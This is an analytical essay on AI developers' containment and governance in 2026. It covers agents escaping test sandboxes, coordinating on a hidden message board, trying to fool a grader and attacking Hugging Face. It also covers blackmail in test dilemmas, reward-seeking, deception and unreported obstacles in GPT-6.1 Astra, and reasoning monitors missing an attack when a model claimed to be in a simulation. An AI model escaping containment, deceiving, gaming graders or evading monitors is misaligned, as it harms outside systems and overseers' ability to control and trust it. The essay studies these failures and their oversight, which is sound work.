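| Late May | During training, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and saw forbidden internet access | Neither account mentions a halt |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| July 4–5 | Agents' activity crashed an internal server, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began fixing the weaknesses it knew about |
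| July 7–8 | Hacking tests resumed, and agents reached the internet again within about a day | Didn't notice |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Didn't notice |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a security incident | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | A security tool raised an alert about OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the tests, then connected them to the attack on Hugging Face |

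The decision on June 27 is the hardest to explain. According to OpenAI's technical report, the responders had already worked out that agents were using an internal server as a message board and a way into the network. But the leaders who handled the outage a week later didn't know the board existed or why it mattered. Boeing's engineers raised the right concerns about MCAS with people who didn't pass them on, and something similar seems to have happened here within a single company.

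OpenAI hasn't said who approved the restart on July 7. It has promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting one, which suggests the old rules were unclear.

OpenAI's response on July 5 addressed the weaknesses that agents had used, but not why they were looking for weaknesses. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. When OpenAI closed one route, agents with the same tasks found another.

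According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents used the new board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were mainly trying to learn how to fool a scoring-system check that OpenAI hadn't actually switched on.

### The monitors that were not running

OpenAI already had AI monitors that might have caught this. They read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) and flag suspicious behavior. Before July, they covered many of the company's frontier training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI explained on August 18 that it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. It hasn't said who decided this.

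OpenAI says the monitoring system it had by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. But staff had improved the system's ability to detect this kind of behavior during the investigation, so the earlier version, which OpenAI had failed to use, might have missed some of it. A page also might not have stopped the test, since staff had already let it continue after a security tool alerted them on June 27.

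The company had also left out the safeguards that protect its products. There was a good reason to leave out some of them, because a filter that blocks hacking would make a model look less capable than it is, and the test was supposed to measure its full ability. But a monitor that only watches doesn't lower a model's score, so the need for accurate results can't explain why the monitors were off.

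### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI first responded on July 20 by blocking ExploitGym entirely and cutting off network access from its research sandboxes. It also paused research in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then restored that work piece by piece. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the attack, along with models derived from it. It had reported the whole model family shut down by July 23, but then found another version, which it shut down on July 29.

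The two-week pause that OpenAI announced in August was narrower, because smaller training runs and work on customer-facing products continued, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post reproduced by traeai that the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. The largest planned run stayed on hold until OpenAI had more evidence of alignment. The company didn't say how much evidence would be enough.

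No regulator ordered these pauses. Altman wrote that OpenAI would "act unilaterally" until the field agreed on shared standards, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). A board committee oversaw the review of the Hugging Face incident, according to OpenAI (2026), but the company's accounts don't identify who decided how long training should stop. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that developers should take enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard instead of waiting for a fixed period. That makes sense, but it gives wide discretion to whoever decides that the standard has been met. OpenAI's head of safety systems and a former leader of its safety teams had both recently left.

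The delay to Astra is the clearest case of OpenAI adding containment before the model had done any harm. A test result prompted the delay, but OpenAI decided on it less than three weeks after learning what its other models had done to Hugging Face, so it's hard to know whether the test result alone would have been enough.

OpenAI stopped again in September. On the 20th, a research model got around its network limits during an ordinary training task, finding information about a person from clues in a blog, according to 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), a Chinese news report. The task did not involve hacking, so the danger extended beyond hacking tests.

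Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. Within hours it announced that it had paused training of its latest models and would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). Reuters reported that training resumed on October 1. The pause lasted 11 days, according to 程's *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (2026). If so, training stopped on about the day of the breach and OpenAI took five days to announce it, but AsiaOne's account puts the decision to pause after the disclosure about government websites.

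During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack its sandboxes, and it fixed the flaws they found. It also replaced the live internet with a large store of saved web pages, so models could still practise searching. The agents found ways to pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be isolated, but in most of those tests the researchers had told them which channel to use or how to encode the messages.

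Three days before OpenAI resumed training, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an aspiration. The only condition OpenAI had publicly set for resuming training was its own confidence.

OpenAI's other business continued while training was paused. The company held its developer conference on September 29, though by late October it had also shelved one model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

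By November, OpenAI had automated some of these decisions. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the system stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. An automatic stop like this would have halted the agents in May as soon as monitoring detected their internet access, regardless of what the staff on duty thought.

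### Open connections at Anthropic and Meta

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three break-ins. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth incident from January. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

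All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside contractor. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In its September assessment, Anthropic was most worried about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed attacking it was part of the exercise. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realized they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

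Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so there was time to step in. OpenAI staff saw warnings but misjudged them, while Anthropic staff apparently had no warnings because nobody was checking whether the sandboxes were closed. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic later ran its newer monitors on the transcripts. The monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior. Those that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated that as true. OpenAI's claim about what it would have caught also relies partly on reading models' reasoning. The claim is more believable for OpenAI's incident than for one like Anthropic's, because OpenAI's agents often wrote openly that they were attacking a real company.

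Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan. It also set requirements for outside partners that want to test unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking. Like OpenAI, it acted on its own authority.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 entered a real website during a test in July and changed a database, according to 程. 程 also lists Google among the developers whose models have caused safety incidents since the summer. According to ABC News, OpenAI's case was the only one disclosed by mid-August in which a model had escaped from a closed test. In the others, the model already had internet access, deliberately or by mistake.

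This difference affects how much blame each developer deserves. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in software that many companies use. Anthropic's models went through a connection that a routine check could have found, and engineers have known for decades to check for such connections. Anthropic acknowledges that good containment would have prevented its incidents even if the models had behaved just as badly.

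### Commercial pressure or misjudgment

The July 7 restart is the best evidence that commercial pressure delayed containment at OpenAI. Responders had found an intruder with administrator control of an internal server two days earlier, and a company in no hurry would probably have found out why its agents were doing this before restarting them. Monitoring also uses computing power that could go towards building products, and OpenAI had concentrated its monitors elsewhere. Access to the live internet was also useful because models that practise on real websites are better prepared for customers' work.

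However, the model that led the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI didn't plan to release, so waiting another week wouldn't have delayed its launch. Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions a deadline. The on-call staff who let the test continue in June had no obvious stake in whether it finished on time.

There is also good evidence that engineers misjudged a new risk. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and there was no known case of hundreds of agents organizing an attack on their own. Even specialists with plenty of time misjudged this kind of behavior. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude had mistaken real systems for simulated ones. By September, after running experiments on the transcripts, it had concluded that Claude was too ready to believe whatever let it continue, and reckless in pursuit of its task. An engineer on call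 could easily have made a similar mistake in one day.

Misjudgment is a better explanation for what happened in May than for what happened in July. By July 7, people at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet, use a secret message board and disrupt a server. The risk was no longer new to the company, even if it was new to the people making the decision. The two explanations are compatible, because a company racing its competitors may not leave anyone enough time to connect an alert in June with an observation in May, even if nobody chooses profit over safety.

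In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a breach much less harmful than the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that it had learned to take the risk seriously. But by then another attack like that one would also have done more damage to its reputation and perhaps led to new regulation, so a company that cared only about money might have stopped too.

Investigators in the Boeing case could read internal minutes on how to describe MCAS, but the public record on OpenAI is mostly what the company chose to publish. The scope of the outside investigation excluded OpenAI's response to the incident. Internal messages from July 5 to 7 would be far more useful than another technical report because they could show whether anyone asked for a longer halt and what answer they got.

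### Incidents that stay out of the record

The disclosed incidents are a selected sample, because a company has to look for an incident, recognize it and, unless a law requires a report, decide to publish it. Anthropic found its cases only after a competitor's disclosure prompted it to search. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had detected and announced it. A smaller victim with a weaker security team might never have noticed. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and most of those cases are much less well documented.

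A company that reports four incidents may be safer than one that reports none, since undiscovered break-ins make a developer look safer than it is. Incident records also leave out successes, which makes developers look worse than they are. If an engineer delays a test because the sandbox looks weak, and nothing goes wrong, there is no incident to disclose.

Anthropic's first search comes closest to providing a failure rate. The three incidents it found involved six runs out of about 141,000, or roughly one in 23,500. At that rate, 50,000 runs with an open connection would produce about two break-ins, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments alone. The rate could be very different at another company, or for a model that is better at hacking.

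## Alignment training and release decisions at AI developers

Alignment training is harder to check than containment because a developer's staff can only watch how a model behaves in the situations they thought to test and guess how it will behave elsewhere.

Developers can also spoil a test without meaning to. Closing a hole in a sandbox makes the sandbox safer, whatever prompted the repair. But training a model until it passes an honesty test might make it honest or might only teach it how to behave in that kind of test, and the score could be the same either way.

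### Training close to the test

In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude 4 models, like other companies' models, sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns from company emails that the man responsible for shutting it down is having an affair, and has the chance to blackmail him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to fix this. It attributes the behavior to a gap in the alignment training, which then consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, while in the dilemmas the model worked on its own with software tools.

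The researchers first generated thousands of dilemmas much like the ones in the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted temptation. This helped surprisingly little, but it worked much better when the model in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons. They then tried training data less like the test, in which a user faces the dilemma and asks Claude for advice.

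| Extra training data | Tokens (word-sized pieces of text) | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them and explaining why | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two methods look equally good on this test, but the model trained on advice did best on Anthropic's automated audit, which covered a wider range of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior on separate audits of this kind. Kutasov and colleagues call this training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much less common.

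Anthropic had already used the narrow method in two products, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training.

Training on other material that looked nothing like the test also helped. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model on stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on the constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with small and mid-sized models, and they acknowledge that their tests can't rule out dangerous behavior in untested situations.

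Seven months later, Anthropic's own interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less encouraging. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because broad training can work better than narrow training and still fall well short of what its designers wanted.

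### Pleasing the grader

A model can also pass a test for the wrong reason. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's work, and the model may learn to pursue whatever the grader rewards instead of what its developers intend. As long as the two match, nobody can tell from the model's behavior which one it is pursuing.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model follows what its grader rewards or what its developer's leaders prefer. The researchers, working at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each snapshot and trained both on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In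 the other copy's documents, the reverse was true. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that forced a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the work.

A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% of the time after learning that it wanted honesty. An earlier snapshot broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. During training, the model's honesty came to depend far more on what it expected the grader to reward.

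A model like this could do very well on an honesty test and then lie when it had no grader to please. Training it against each lie might only teach it more about what graders like. Safety-trained models may behave better than these snapshots, and the trend appeared on only some tasks. The experiment may also get harder to run, because when the researchers told GPT-5.5 what the grader and the user each wanted, it treated the conflict as a test and sided with the user.

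Developers can check a model's written reasoning for the wrong motive, but Lindsey warns that this check is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why a quick fix can look like the best one

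Suppose a company trains 100 models, 20 of which would misbehave in some unfamiliar situation. A test catches 16 of the 20 and passes the other 84 models, so about 5% of the models that pass are unsafe. The company then trains all 100 on cases like the test. This makes no model safer, but the test now catches only one of the 20, so 99 models pass and about 19% of those are unsafe.

An executive who saw only the pass rate would think the training had worked and have a commercial reason not to ask for a second opinion. Holmstrom and Milgrom described this problem, but here working towards the measure also makes it less informative.

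At Anthropic, the narrow fix of training on the test took about 28 times as much data as the advice method to reach the same score. It does save researchers' time, because the idea is obvious, whereas the advice data went through several rounds of drafting and rewriting. When the researchers skipped the last rewrite, the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of about 1%. A team with two weeks before a launch might reasonably not get as far as that last rewrite.

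Evidence also suggests that fixes for a known problem can work beyond the tests and models used to develop them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods for ten failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's rules. Each agent tried to improve several safety benchmarks at once and could train its target model for about 30 minutes at a time on a single chip. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in long audit conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours.

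A higher test score can reflect a real improvement, at least for failures that researchers already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues could tell that their fixes were real because they held back one benchmark. A developer can do the same by keeping some tests from the staff who train the model, but it must avoid training on those tests when the results are bad.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was highly deceptive and would go beyond what a user had asked without checking back. Kobie's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (2026) reports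 that it also failed to tell people what it had or hadn't done.

Jain described the problem as a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and avoiding "laziness" when it meets an obstacle. Customers pay for agents that get past obstacles, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also persistent, so training for persistence can make a model both easier to sell and more dangerous.

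The timing was awkward for OpenAI, which held its annual developer conference the next day. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model (the product of the first and broadest stage of training) for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the failings that had stopped the release.

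The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited at most two months longer than planned for an improved model. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions there, but this didn't change the underlying model.

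OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, called a system card, also describes more signs that the model recognized when it was being tested, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). In some tests, the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A good score is weaker evidence of good behavior when a model often recognizes tests, for the reasons Højmark and colleagues give.

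OpenAI shelved a model that was more deceptive than the one already on sale, then released another that did about as well as the one on sale. These decisions would fit a rule that each model must be roughly as safe as the last. Such a rule is easy to apply, but it permits unsafe releases if the starting model is unsafe. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had attacked targets in simulations without permission, and more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

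### Whose decision it was

Jackson, writing in the AI publication Transformer, thinks OpenAI made the right decision and deserves credit, but finds it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's to make. Some of the reasons are specific to OpenAI, which had repeatedly failed to secure its models and apparently took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had got into government medical data. More generally, any developer gains from having the best model on the market. Even if OpenAI keeps choosing well, Anthropic might take advantage of its delays, and Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have a strong incentive to catch up by ignoring safety concerns. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

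One reader replied that only OpenAI could decide not to release the model, because OpenAI had created it. This seems right about a developer's freedom to withhold a model, since hardly anyone would want a government to force the release of a model its makers consider unsafe. But a government could also have the right to forbid a release, and Jackson is worried about the models that developers decide to sell.

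OpenAI's decision to cancel the launch is only modest evidence that it would put safety ahead of profit, because releasing the model and dealing with another incident could have cost more. Jackson anticipated the objection that OpenAI cancelled the launch to make its technology look powerful, and pointed to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, which would make the announcement an expensive advertisement.

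The best argument for leaving the decision with OpenAI comes from the delegation models. Jain's staff could weigh persistence against overreach because they had trained the model and seen its failures. An official who couldn't test models would be like the uninformed boss in Aghion and Tirole's model. The UK institute's results suggest that a government can build some of this expertise. A government could also set a minimum standard for deception without finding the ideal balance between laziness and overreach. Such a standard would have caught a model as bad as GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have been.

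### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A few days after the Astra announcement, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on October 1, and a week later the three published a four-page letter disputing the company's reasons. Two of them had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) give the fullest accounts.

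| | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni | The Hugging Face investigation and commitments to keep AI models monitorable | Spoke too much to outside safety organizations | Never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR, which was examining the Hugging Face attack | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
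| Wang | Program manager on the safety team | Opened an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked |

OpenAI says an investigation found that all three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In their letter, they ask OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning monitorable, honor its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and protect open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. An unnamed research leader at OpenAI "strongly" agreed with these recommendations in an internal memo.

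The two sides therefore agree on which policies the researchers wanted, and that OpenAI accused them of mishandling information. They disagree on whether the accusation is true and whether it was the real reason. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information it means, who received it or which rules it applied. Korbak says he got no details and nothing in writing. METR declined to comment.

OpenAI has also been unclear about whether the dismissals were related to METR. It did not link them to METR when it spoke to Forlini, but it told NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that the mishandling included that work.

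Both accounts could be partly true. Employees whose job is to explain internal records to outsiders must often judge what is sensitive, and they will sometimes be wrong. If many employees break the same rules, a company can punish only those it finds inconvenient. Knowing how OpenAI treated staff outside the safety teams who made similar mistakes would help, but only OpenAI has those records. A company does need to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and publishing the details could expose those secrets again.

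Whatever OpenAI's motive was, the effect on the remaining staff could be the same. Employees who can't tell which conversation with METR led to Korbak losing his job have good reason to avoid all of them. The researchers, who are not neutral witnesses, say that former colleagues have become afraid to speak, but nobody has published a survey of OpenAI staff like the one at Boeing.

In an earlier dispute of this kind, in 2024, OpenAI dismissed two other researchers with ties to its safety teams, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

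### Influence without a dispute at Anthropic

Safety staff had more success in addressing blackmail by Anthropic's models. They noticed the behavior during the first alignment assessment that Anthropic had run on a model family still in training. They then found a likely cause and tested remedies, which changed how Anthropic trained every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards.

But Anthropic introduced the broader training in later models, after it had released Claude 4. Its account also records no disagreement between safety staff and executives. The case is therefore evidence that the company listened to its researchers when their advice improved the next product, but not of what it would have done if they had asked for a delay that the executives didn't want.

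An employee who loses an argument, or doesn't expect to win one, can resign in public. Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of working on pre-training, the first stage of building a model, at Anthropic and OpenAI. The resignation letter drew more than 100 million views within days and helped bring three senators with very different views on AI behind the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). Few internal memos are likely to have had as much effect, but an employee can only do this once and afterwards can't see what the company is doing. The case isn't evidence that Anthropic overruled its safety team, because Coxon worked on building models and NPR names OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face as one of the causes of the resignation.

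### Powers that would make a difference

Safety staff need access to more than the finished model. Anthropic's researchers discovered that narrow training was weak only because they could compare differently trained models on a separate audit. Højmark and colleagues needed snapshots from partway through a training run, which an outsider could not have studied without OpenAI's help. Access also puts employees at risk, as Wang's and Korbak's accounts suggest. A written record of what each person may open and share would protect honest staff and make real violations easier to prove.

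Safety staff's right to delay a release is harder to assess. Jain publicly explained the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, but when executives and safety staff agree on a cancellation, no one may ever find out whether the staff could have insisted on it. OpenAI had moved its safety teams under a vice president of research earlier in the year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this would give the teams an earlier and more direct say in launches. Critics replied that a team inside the research organization has less power to block a launch.

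The Astra decision gives Chen's view some support, because the reorganized team's findings stopped a launch. A better test would be a case in which the research leaders wanted to launch. It would matter most then that an employee had a formal right to delay the release for, say, two weeks while the board looked at the evidence.

A complaint that bypasses management has to reach someone who can overrule management. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the three researchers, who had already lost their jobs, addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. The Safety Advisory Group only advises OpenAI's leadership, so it is of limited use for a complaint about that leadership.

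One way to protect safety team members while still allowing dismissals is to require a company to give written reasons and show its evidence to a board committee or an outside arbitrator before dismissing them. The evidence could stay confidential, which would address OpenAI's legitimate concern about secrets. If such a process had upheld the October dismissals, OpenAI's account would be much easier to believe.

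Executives can also take back powers that they have granted. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which was working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That October OpenAI dissolved a second team, which worked on readiness for AGI. In early 2026 it disbanded its mission alignment team and moved the seven staff elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Some of these changes may have been sensible management decisions, but a right to delay a launch would have given a team little power if executives could dissolve the team before the launch date.

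## Scores of how AI developers keep their safety commitments

It is harder for a company to withdraw a published promise unnoticed than to dissolve an internal team. Outsiders have begun to score how well AI developers keep such promises. They turn each promise into indicators, or questions specific enough to answer from documents, then search what the company has published and grade what they find.

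Choosing the indicators takes a lot of judgement. In 2023, for example, AI companies promised the White House they would empower their trust and safety teams, but nobody defined "empower". *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave a company the point if it publicly identified such a team and documented that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only two of the 16 companies, Google and Inflection, passed. Raters who had counted safety staff instead might have passed different companies.

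### Promises to the White House

Fifteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments with the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report their models' limitations. The White House did not set up a way to check whether they kept these promises.

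Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time, so the rubric left a good deal of room for opinion.

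The 16 companies scored 53% on average, with a standard deviation of 19.5 percentage points. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

The scores for individual commitments are more informative than the overall average. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information about risks with the government. Wang and colleagues give the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in one place and 23% in another, apparently because they give Palantir zero in one and full marks in the other.

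The companies did best on watermarking, which labels audio and images as AI-generated, with an average of 92%. But many passed because they made no audio or images. A company could earn four of the 30 points this way, as many as Apple earned in total.

### The AI Safety Index

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies against a fixed standard of good practice, rather than against companies' own promises as the White House study did. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026, from company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey that five of the companies answered.

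The panel included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger and the governance researcher Robert Trager. Each expert graded the domains they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. The highest possible score is 4.3.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
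|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
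| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Developers scored lowest on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The panel also found that their safety frameworks rarely contained numerical thresholds, so outsiders could seldom tell what result would trigger stronger safeguards. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial to measure how much the model under review would help people cause harm.

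OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal deployment. It said that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, which left much of the risk from internal use unexamined.

The panel's most serious finding about commitments was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

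### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's change is the easiest to examine because the company has published both versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic would "pause training" if a model in training became capable enough to need stronger security than the company had, and would wait until that security was ready. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic promises to delay only in certain situations.

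| Situation | May 2025 policy | February 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Pause until the required security is in place | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All close competitors have strong safeguards | The same | Delay as needed to match them |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | The same, but Anthropic might lower its requirements if the competitor posed a serious risk to the world | No promise to delay |

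The old pledge was weaker than its reputation, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to admit the overall danger and press the US government to act. The new policy removes the promise, although Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The July 2026 version of the policy still had an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

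Anthropic's main argument is that a company that pauses alone may let careless rivals set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing didn't prove that the risk was high, and a laboratory trial took so long that better models had appeared by the end. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped.

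Anthropic argued that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report in which the research organization RAND calls its own SL5 security standard "currently not possible". That example overstates the difficulty, because Anthropic itself recommends security at roughly SL4, one level lower, for the most dangerous capabilities.

The best argument for the revision comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led it and defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks some of the old requirements distorted Anthropic's safety work. According to Gallagher, he said they created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting otherwise could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He doesn't believe Anthropic's judgements were unreasonable. But banks in a similar position understated their risks, so it is reasonable to worry that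 AI developers would too.

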